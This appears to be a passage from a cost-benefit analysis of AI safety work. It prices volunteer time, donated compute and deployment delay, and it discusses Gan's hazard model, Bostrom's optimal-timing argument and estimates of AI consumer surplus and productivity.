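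### Free software

The value placed on unpaid work can depend heavily on what would replace it. Open-source software, for example, is code that anyone may use and change without paying, and volunteers write some of it. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that programmers could rewrite the most widely used packages once for $4.15 billion, but that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses. According to The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*, the world spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020.

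For both figures, a standard formula converts lines of code into hours of work, which are multiplied by programmers' pay. For the larger figure, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies that use it. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) points out that counting lines ignores maintenance and non-technical work, which may take more of a volunteer's time than writing the first version.

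Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that companies would not all write their own copies, but would buy the software from firms that stepped in to supply it. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou consider this possibility in an appendix, where one firm rebuilds the software and charges for it, and the result is only $177 million. Whitacre prefers this figure, but no firm would spend $4.15 billion on rewriting the software to collect $177 million unless it could collect that sum every year for decades.

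An example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose 1,000 firms use a free invoice-reading program that took $20,000 of work to write. If the program vanished and each firm wrote its own, they would spend $20 million in total. If one company rewrote it and sold copies for $500, the firms would pay up to $500,000, but most of that would be a transfer to the seller. Society would lose the $20,000 of work, plus the program's value to firms that wouldn't pay $500. The $20 million figure would be right only if nobody could sell or share a copy, which is unlikely.

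Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou put the value in use of open-source software between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion, according to Wladawsky-Berger's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (2026). He also describes a late-2025 survey of 567 organisations, which reported benefits from using open-source software of 4.8 times its cost. This measure doesn't require imagining a world without free software, but it relies on companies' own estimates, and the Linux Foundation, which ran the survey, supports open-source projects.

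None of these sums measures what the programmers gave up. The $4.15 billion is the value of their hours at market pay, which is the right cost only for hours that would otherwise have gone to paid programming. Some of those hours were also paid. In the same survey, 72 percent of organisations contributed to open-source projects, and 47 percent submitted bug fixes or patches, so an analyst who treats every contribution as volunteering will count some companies' paid work as unpaid.

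### Unpaid work in AI safety

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin, estimates that the camp costs $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. This counts only the organisers' spending and leaves out unpaid time. The lower figure assumes a budget of $60,000 and 100 participants, 5 of whom become researchers because of the camp.

In its 2024 edition, AI Safety Camp expected team members to work at least five hours a week for 15 weeks, or 75 hours each. A hundred people would work 7,500 hours, worth $187,500 at $25 an hour, or about three times the organisers' budget. Counting this time raises the cost per new researcher from $12,000 to $49,500. Arb Research had compared the camp favourably with grants for people learning to do safety research, which cost an average of $53,000 a year. The higher figure removes most of the camp's cost advantage, although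 the grants also cost society more than $53,000 if their recipients could have earned more elsewhere.

The higher figure needs a different correction because it includes stipends. AI Safety Camp's *Funding Case* for a later edition asked for $300,000, of which $230,000 was mainly for stipends of $1,000 for team members and $1,500 for research leads. The analyst has already priced these people's hours, so adding their stipends would count the same time twice. The stipends are also low pay, since $1,000 for 75 hours is about $13 an hour, and the camp had no money for stipends when it recruited its 2026 project leads.

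The benefits should include what participants get in return for their work. Of the 20 people who answered Arb Research's question about job applications, 14 had listed their camp project on an application. Part of the advantage this gives them comes at the expense of other applicants.

Good figures on how many people do independent safety research without funding are hard to find, but a year of one person's work can be priced by its opportunity cost. Suppose Lena leaves a job paying $90,000 a year and lives on her savings while she studies how models hide information from their users. If her old work was worth what it paid, the cost to society is $90,000 minus whatever the greater freedom is worth to her. Her rent is not an extra cost, since she would have paid it anyway. If she had lost her job and could not find another, the cost would be the value of her free time, or about $54,000 under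 the 60 percent rule.

Lena's work is harder to value than her time. Arb Research estimated from one fund's grants that supporting a safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. Using this as the replacement cost could overstate the value of her work, because a funder may have turned her down after judging her project to be worth less. The funder may also have run out of money. AI Safety Camp's organisers describe grant funding as tight and name salary funding as one of the field's main bottlenecks, so a rejection is weaker evidence of low quality than it would be in a better-funded field. The organisers have been in a similar position themselves. Early in 2024, the camp warned donors that their "personal runways are running out", meaning the money they were living on.

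Mentoring and reviewing take fewer hours but often cost more per hour, because experienced people do them. AI Safety Camp requires project leads to give at least 10 hours a week, or 140 hours over the 14 weeks of the 2026 edition. The leads also choose their teams from the applications, and the organisers ask earlier leads and a few others to comment on proposals. A mentor who could earn $400,000 for a 2,000-hour year gives up $200 for every hour she takes from paid work, so spending five hours a week on a newcomer for 12 weeks costs her $12,000.

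When the mentor is a safety researcher, the loss may be to safety research. If she spends a week commenting on 20 proposals, she learns nothing new about models that week, and whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the proposals improve. If she does this during hours her employer pays for, those hours are already part of the cost of her job. In the example project, any time the four researchers spend supervising volunteers is already included in their $1.6 million of forgone output, so adding it again here would count it twice.

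### The example project's volunteers

Suppose the nonprofit asks its volunteers what they would have done with the 2,000 hours. They say that 500 would have gone to paid work at $70 an hour and 1,500 to leisure that they value at $25 an hour. Their time then costs

500 × $70 + 1,500 × $25 = $72,500

The $25 hourly rate would suit students who could earn about $40 an hour and already study or work 20 to 25 hours a week, because the applicants Mas and Pallais studied valued free time at 64 percent of their wage at those hours. The rate would be too low for engineers who volunteer after a full working day.

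| Assumption about the volunteers | Calculation | Cost of their time |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure hours are as pleasant on the project as elsewhere | 500 × $70 | $35,000 |
| Leisure is worth $25 an hour | 500 × $70 + 1,500 × $25 | $72,500 |
| Leisure is worth 60 percent of a $70 wage | 500 × $70 + 1,500 × $42 | $98,000 |
| Every hour costs $70 | 2,000 × $70 | $140,000 |

Pricing every hour at $70, a common shortcut, nearly doubles the estimate here. It would be right if all the volunteers had turned down paid work. The first row is already net of the volunteers' enjoyment, so an analyst who uses it should not also count that enjoyment as a gain. A few senior mentors could change the estimate more than the choice between $25 and $42. If people who earn $200 an hour worked 100 of the 500 hours taken from paid work, the estimate would rise from $72,500 to $85,500.

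Hiring staff to do the same work at $60 an hour would have cost the nonprofit $120,000 if they needed all 2,000 hours, or $84,000 if they needed only 1,400. This replacement cost estimates what the volunteers' work is worth, so it does not go in the cost column.

The $120,000 doesn't belong in the project's benefits either. The volunteers' work helps produce the safety result, so the value of the result already includes it. Replacement cost is useful for a narrower purpose, deciding whether to use volunteers for this work at all. On these figures it makes sense to use them, because the project gets work worth $120,000 for time that costs $72,500.

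## Pricing compute and delay

The example project's remaining input is donated compute with a list price of $500,000. Its opportunity cost to society depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used.

When a laboratory decides what to run this month, the price of its chips is mostly a sunk cost, so what it gives up is the other work those chips could have done. That work can be worth much more than the compute bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on running Claude for paying customers. That is about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar spent serving them.

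Suppose a safety team needs compute that costs the laboratory $1 million. If the laboratory takes it from paying customers at once, they lose services they were paying about $6.8 million for. If the team asks 18 months ahead, the laboratory can order extra chips, and the cost is the $1 million it takes to supply and run them. Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. The $6.8 million is an average, and a sensible laboratory would cut its least valuable services first, so the real loss would be smaller. Even so, planning compute in advance probably makes safety research much cheaper.

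### Lost profit and lost services

A laboratory's loss can be larger or smaller than society's, because a rival may serve the same customers. Suppose a laboratory moves some chips from serving customers to safety research for a month. The customers were paying $1 million for services worth $1.3 million to them, and the chips use $100,000 of electricity either way.

| Party | No rival can serve the customers | A rival has idle chips | A rival's chips are all busy |
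|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Its customers | −$300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Rival | $0 | +$900,000 | $0 |
| Customers the rival drops | $0 | $0 | −$50,000 |
| Society | −$1,300,000 | −$100,000 | −$1,050,000 |

In the middle case the customers switch to an equally good service, and society loses only the electricity that the rival's chips use. In the last case the rival makes room by dropping customers who paid it $1 million for services worth $1.05 million to them. The laboratory loses the same $1 million in every case, so its lost profit is a poor guide to the social cost unless the analyst knows what the laboratory's rivals can do.

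The last case probably fits the current market best, since customers already want more compute than Anthropic has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-funded labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Rivals could therefore rent more chips, but they would often have to outbid someone already using them. When all chips are in use, the market price is a fair estimate of the loss, because the customers who drop out are those who valued the service at little more than its price.

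The two losses differ even more when the chips come from capability research. If one laboratory slows down by three months and its rivals don't, its customers can switch to a rival's better model, so society loses little but the laboratory may lose much of its business. If every laboratory slows down by three months, none falls behind, but all users wait three months longer. A company therefore has a strong reason to prefer a joint slowdown to slowing down alone, even though society loses more from the joint one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

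### How laboratories divide their compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that spending served paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude accounted for up to $640 million, and that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025.

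Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. For research that AI carried out itself, the safety share was 12 percent. These figures may be too low, because Anthropic classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. If research uses at most 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, 6 percent of research compute is at most about 4 percent of the total. This calculation is rough because it combines one week's usage with six months' spending.

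Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish this kind of figure regularly. Without such figures, outsiders can't check whether laboratories keep their promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Within a year it had disbanded the team responsible, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team's compute had never come close to 20 percent.

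A pledge of this form also shrinks as a share of the laboratory's compute. If that compute doubles every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock is about 1 percent of the 2027 stock. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies agreed with the White House to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, but Gan notes that the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety.

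### Who should give up the compute

Gan's model compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research, measuring how much protection each provides per unit of service that customers lose. It follows one laboratory through an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and it initially allocates 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers.

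The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that this happens if it hasn't happened yet, is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk from having a model of a given capability, k is the risk from each step up in capability, speed is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety knowledge reduces every later hazard in the same proportion, so adding 0.69 to S halves all of them. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives 75 percent.

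Half of what the laboratory learns about safety comes from watching the models it has released, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half rises with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator tries to minimize H within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the laboratory. Customers may not lose more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

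If the compute comes from customers, the laboratory can cut their share from 45 to 35.2 percent and raise the safety share to 14.8 percent. Customers lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value they get from it, because in the model they give up their least valuable uses first. Every new AI model still arrives on time.

If capability research gives up the compute, customers keep their share but lose in two ways:

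- Better models arrive later. Halving the research share slows progress to 71 percent of its old pace and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months.
- The compute that research releases at the end also arrives later. Capability research then needs no more chips, so customers could move from 45 percent of the compute to 95 percent, and every month of delay is a month without the extra 50 points.

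In return, safety knowledge has more time to build up before each dangerous level of capability. The laboratory also spends longer at each level, which adds risk, but in Gan's baseline the first effect is much larger. A unit of compute moved to safety removes 25 percent more hazard if it is taken from capability research than if it is taken from serving customers.

The comparison therefore depends on the second loss. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, starting from the 35.2 percent customer share. Services are measured in units of the model's index, not money.

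| Where the compute comes from | Fall in H | Services lost | Fall in H per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the compute it later frees | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good options when customers end up with 63.5 percent of the compute after the takeoff period, which gives them 34 percent more services than they had just before the period ended. If they would get a larger share, finishing on time is worth a lot to them, and they should give up the compute now. If they would get a smaller share, a delay harms them little, and capability research should give up compute too. Their share might be smaller because a laboratory's training centres are badly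 suited to serving customers.

The threshold rises to 106.5 percent if the regulator lets customers lose three times as much, because losing compute hurts customers more when they have little left. No customer share can reach that figure, so taking compute from research then always does less harm. The same is true when research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute, since a small cut then causes little delay. Gan concludes that Anthropic's 2026 accounts support taking safety compute from capability research, because at least 73 percent of its spending went on something other than paying customers. However, that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

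Taking compute for safety research from customers at a constant rate cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, while using it early cuts the probability to 51 percent. Under the early plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share is back at 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early use works better because the knowledge gained protects against all the later danger, and customers lose less while models are weak and chips are few. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same approach cuts it to 14 percent.

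These results follow from an assumed scenario and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40 percent. If safety research were a quarter as productive, all else equal, the probability without intervention would be 97.9 percent, and a constant 14.5 percent share for safety would lower it only to 96.8 percent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. The model is more useful for its account of what customers lose than for its probabilities.

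Some plans don't require customers to lose anything. IFP, an American think tank, proposes giving companies incentives to move compute and staff out of automated AI research if it becomes too dangerous. The companies would shift these resources either to customers and new applications or to making the research safer. In Gan's model, the first choice would give customers more services immediately, but the takeoff period would end later.

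### When compute costs more

Gan's regulator sets the shares directly. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, instead let competing developers choose their own, and they study what happens when the price of compute changes. Their developers race for a single prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

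odds of avoiding disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The parameter θ measures the safety tax, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's term for the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. When θ is large, each gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve.

Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper compute leads a developer with 4-to-1 odds of avoiding disaster to double its compute without changing how it divides it. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 2.8 to 1, so the probability of disaster rises from 20 to 26 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 4.8 to 1 and the probability falls to 17 percent. Nobody has measured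 θ well enough to know which case is closer to the truth.

A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. This assumes a fixed prize, since a developer who gains from better performance even without competitors would have less reason to shift its effort to safety. A small subsidy can do harm if it goes to a developer who is slightly more careful than its rival, because the rival may cut corners to keep up and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the added risk. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

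Their model measures safety but not welfare. A tax that made compute more expensive would also affect hospitals, film studios and everybody else who rents chips. The tax payments would be a transfer to the government, but the work these users gave up because of the higher price would be a loss to society. A proposal to raise the price of compute has to be justified on both safety and welfare.

### The cost of waiting

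Delay has a cost even when no customer loses any compute. Suppose a laboratory releases six models over two years, and each is worth $1 billion a month more to users than the one before. Holding back one model for a month of extra testing costs users $1 billion if the others still arrive on time, but $6 billion if all six are delayed by a month. If the testing cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points, it is worth $2 billion, which justifies the delay only in the first case. Whether such testing is worthwhile therefore depends largely on whether it can run alongside the development of the next model.

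Over longer periods, how much a delay matters depends on whose losses count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that every second of delay in settling space wastes a vast number of possible lives. But he concluded that anyone who cares about those lives should worry much more about risk than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so losing 10 million years at the start removes only about 1 percent of a billion-year future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

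Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different answer by counting only people who are alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 5 million a month, and he expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to prevent most such deaths if it goes well. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it stopped ageing, and their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when

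(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The 1,400 years account for most of this result. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets the laboratory wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ the chance after a successful one, and P the current risk that the launch kills everyone. If a year of life is equally good before and after, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers P by more than about

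m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

With a life expectancy of 40 years, m₀ is 1/40, and with 1,400 years, m₁ is 1/1,400. If P is 20 percent, waiting has to lower it by 1.9 percentage points a year, or 0.16 points a month, to be worthwhile. The next table applies this rule to a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
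| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Bostrom finds that waiting is pointless if safety research progresses very slowly, and that the wait can be short if it progresses very fast. He also finds that discounting future years at 3 percent a year generally makes the best wait longer, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. A better quality of life after the launch makes the best wait shorter.

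A constant yearly death risk of 1/40 overstates deaths in the first few years of delay. It implies about 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but the actual rate of 170,000 a day is only 62 million a year, because most people alive now will not die until they are old. At the current death rate, a launch risk of 20 percent would have to fall by only about 0.05 percentage points a month to justify waiting. The model's optimal delays would therefore be longer, at least for the near future.

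Medicine could also improve without superintelligence. If that gave people 400 years left instead of 40, the required fall would be about 0.01 points a month. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on slow progress from ordinary medicine as well as fast progress from superintelligence.

The most serious objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers humanity's survival instead, so the downside of waiting is the chance that some other disaster strikes first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year and the AI risk is 20 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points in Bostrom's version. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. He also warns that people who value only their own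 survival should accept bigger gambles, so sharing safety techniques with them may not always reduce the overall risk.

Bostrom presents his calculation as an incomplete guide. In his preface to the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse extinction risk but left it out to limit the paper's length. In the discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he is not claiming that counting only existing people is correct all things considered. The commenter also accepts that many people want their children to have happy lives, which favours waiting, and want the same for their parents, which favours speed.

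Bostrom's advice on how to spend the time conflicts with Gan's. For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Gan finds that the laboratory should do most of the extra safety research early. They differ because Bostrom places the danger at launch, while in Gan's model a laboratory can lose control of its AI at any point during development. Someone who expects the danger to come from models still in the laboratory should therefore prefer to do the safety research early, even if users would lose just as much from a delay right before release.

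### The example project's compute

The donated chips cost society $500,000 if customers would have bought the computing time at the list price. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the cost is the electricity they use, about $50,000. Any tax relief the donor receives is a transfer.

| What the chips would have done | Social cost |
|---|---|
| Stood idle | $50,000 |
| Had an even chance of standing idle or serving customers | $275,000 |
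| Served customers who get a 30 percent discount | $350,000 |
| Served customers at the list price | $500,000 |

The $500,000 figure is the better starting point when laboratories have more customers than they can serve. It would also be about right if the donor took the chips from capability research, because a laboratory that divides its compute well gets about the same value from the last chip in each use. Using the $50,000 figure requires evidence from the donor, for example that the project's jobs ran only at night or stopped whenever a customer needed the chips. If another safety team would have received the donation, the opportunity cost is the value of that team's research, which the list price doesn't measure.

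The donated compute is worth $500,000, less than a hundredth of a percent of what Anthropic spent in six months. Donating it would not noticeably postpone any model, so delay adds nothing to the project's cost.

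## Measuring what deployment gives people, after costs

An AI service can benefit the people who use it, the companies that supply it and people who never touch it. Its net gain is

consumer surplus + producers' gains + spillovers

Producers' gains are revenue minus the value of everything the company uses up, and a harmful spillover enters as a negative number.

Suppose a woman pays $10 a month for a translation app that is worth $30 to her. Serving her costs the company $4, and poor translations in her emails waste $1 of other people's time. Her surplus is $20, the company gains $6 and other people lose $1, so the app adds $25 a month. If the company gave the app away, her surplus would be $30, the company would lose $4 and the total would still be $25.

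An analyst can easily subtract the price twice, because the customer's $20 surplus already accounts for the $10 she paid. Subtracting the company's $4 cost without adding the $10 it received is a similar mistake, because an analyst who counts a firm's costs has to count its revenue too.

The example project sells nothing, so it has no deployment gains of its own. The $500,000 compute cost already accounts for the customers who might have used its donated chips.

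### Asking people what it would take to give AI up

The $183 billion estimate of consumer surplus from AI tools uses a method that researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described in April 2026. They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person one question, whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

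A single yes or no reveals little about one person, but across a whole sample the answers show what share of users would refuse each sum. That is a demand curve. The researchers fitted a smooth one to the answers:

share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

They chose α and β to match the data as closely as possible. The median valuation is e^(−α/β), the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area between $0 and $500 under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer. For example, if 70 percent would refuse $1 and 69 percent would refuse $2, the first two dollars add about $0.70 and $0.69 to the mean.

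The last step multiplies the mean by the number of users and by 12 months.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The 2025 median is uncertain because the paper gives it as $3.40 in the abstract, $3.39 in a table and $2.27 in two other places. The typical user's valuation therefore rose either threefold or fivefold. This doesn't affect the totals, which use the means.

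The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. If five people would want $1, $3, $10, $100 and $500 to give it up, the median is $10 and the mean is about $123. The mean is the right figure for calculating the total gain, which includes what the heaviest users gain. Multiplying the 2026 median by the number of users and months would give only $16 billion.

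Using the mean makes the result depend on the people whose valuations are hardest to measure. In the survey, 12 percent refused even $500, and the method caps every valuation at that amount. At $500 each, they would account for $60 of the $124.50 mean. If they wanted $1,000 on average, the yearly total would be $83 billion higher. If some of them refused without much thought, the total is too high. Nobody had to go without AI for a month, so the respondents' answers had no consequences for them.

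The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the rise in total value from $172 billion to $183 billion came from new users. Of the $56 billion increase between July 2025 and March 2026, about $31 billion came from higher individual valuations, $19 billion from new users, and the rest from the interaction between the two.

The question is about losing every AI tool at once, so the answers measure the value of having AI at all. They don't show what people would pay to keep a chatbot slightly faster or more capable. Customers lose that smaller amount when a laboratory moves a few percent of its chips to safety work.

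### What the figure already leaves out

Someone who gives up a service also stops paying for it. If a subscriber gets $50 of value from a chatbot each month and pays $20, she should accept $30 to go without it, because she also keeps the $20. The amount she accepts is therefore already net of the price.

The same reasoning probably applies to her time. If she spends six hours a month using the chatbot, giving it up frees those hours, and a careful answer would already account for that. An analyst who then subtracts the value of the six hours would be counting them twice. This is less certain for time than for the price, because people may think of a subscription fee more readily than of their time.

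Her answer doesn't include what it costs the company to serve her or what her use does to other people. The Stanford researchers say theirs is not a full welfare analysis and that it leaves out effects such as digital addiction, lost or gained expertise and changes in the rate of scientific discovery.

It may also leave out her employer's gain. Nearly half of the respondents used AI at work, but an employee who finishes a report sooner may get little of the benefit herself. METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For someone earning $12,500 a month, that is about $3,600, or 29 times the Stanford mean. METR considers this weak evidence because it used an AI model to estimate the salaries, some people's answers exceeded their entire pay, and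 the value of the extra work goes mainly to employers.

### What firms spend

The Stanford researchers compare consumer surplus with revenue, citing a forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on generative AI models in 2025, and conclude that users receive most of the gains. This would fit William Nordhaus's estimate, which they also cite, that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the social returns from major advances in the late twentieth century. But a company can charge very little for a service that is expensive to supply, so revenue doesn't measure cost.

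In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) distinguishes the cost of training a model from the cost of running it. Training is a large, occasional investment. Running the model uses chip time for every question, whereas supplying another copy of a word processor costs almost nothing.

In the first half of 2026, at most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying and free users, and an analyst would treat most of the rest as investment. After paying for the compute to serve those users, Anthropic had about $13.3 billion of revenue left to cover staff, research and everything else.

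How to treat the investment depends on the decision. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and customers use it for a year. An analyst judging whether the model was worth building should charge $250 million to each month, or $500 million if a better model replaces it after six months. Once the model exists, the $3 billion is a sunk cost, so keeping it in service is worthwhile as long as users gain more than it costs to run.

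Anthropic's costs can't be subtracted directly from the $183 billion surplus, because the surplus covers American users of every company's AI tools, while the costs are for serving Anthropic's customers worldwide. A rougher test, which leaves spillovers aside, is that AI tools make the United States better off unless their suppliers lose more than $183 billion a year on serving Americans. By comparison, Anthropic's entire compute bill was running at about $18 billion a year.

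### Time saved, multiplied by a wage

Another way to value deployment is to multiply the hours that workers save by their hourly pay. If 10 million office workers each save two hours a week for 46 weeks a year and earn $30 an hour, the gain is $27.6 billion a year. Adding this to consumer surplus would count some of the gain twice. A freelance translator who would want $200 to give up AI for a month, for example, is thinking largely of the hours it saves her.

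The calculation assumes that workers save the hours, that the work is as good as before, that the measured tasks represent the whole job, and that people use the saved time for something worth their wage, but any of these assumptions may be wrong.

AI can bring large productivity gains on single tasks, but people judge their own time savings badly. Bengio and colleagues cite a review that found gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an experiment on simple tasks in which participants expected to need 43 seconds with AI but took 86. On the easiest versions, they were 10 seconds slower with AI than without it.

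METR found the same kind of error among experts in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer with AI than without it.

AI tools have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and the newcomers 4 percent less, although both margins of error include no change. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from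 $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some people, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

**Whether the work is as good.** *Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes subtracting the cost of extra mistakes:

net saving per task = minutes saved − (extra share of tasks with a defect × minutes needed to deal with a defect)

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. If a defect takes 900 minutes, each task takes 9 minutes more of the organisation's time than before. The extra work often falls on someone other than the tool's user. If junior lawyers draft contracts faster but leave more errors, the partner who checks them falls behind. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a model of such workflows to show that waiting times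 can rise sharply even while the typical task gets quicker, and that estimates based on average savings then overstate what the organisation gains.

**Whether the tasks are typical.** People use AI most where it helps most. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Each document and each code change takes an hour, so she produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and she produces four documents and eight code changes. Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours before AI, a gain of 50 percent.

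METR's formulas define two gains from AI. The first is the total time the old tasks took before AI divided by the total time they take now, and the second is the same ratio for the new tasks. If people allocate their time sensibly, the increase in the value of their work lies between the two. For example, a day's work might be worth the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other.

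| Measure | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Increase in the value of a day's work | 41% | 124% |
| Time saved on the new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The gap widens as AI improves, because people take on jobs they would never have attempted otherwise. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but that doesn't mean the dashboard is worth a week of her time. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

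Estimates based on what people ask chatbots have the same weakness. In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory calculated that Claude could raise productivity by about 17 percent, based on people using it for 11 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and saving 80 percent of the time on them. METR thinks this is probably too high. A manager who saves 80 percent of the time on the memos she gives to Claude might save less if she also gave it the ones she now writes herself.

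Counting output has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

**How workers use the time AI saves.** *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in 2025. Those who had used AI at work in the past week reported that it reduced their working time by 3.8 percent on average. Workers who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008), and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure during working hours.

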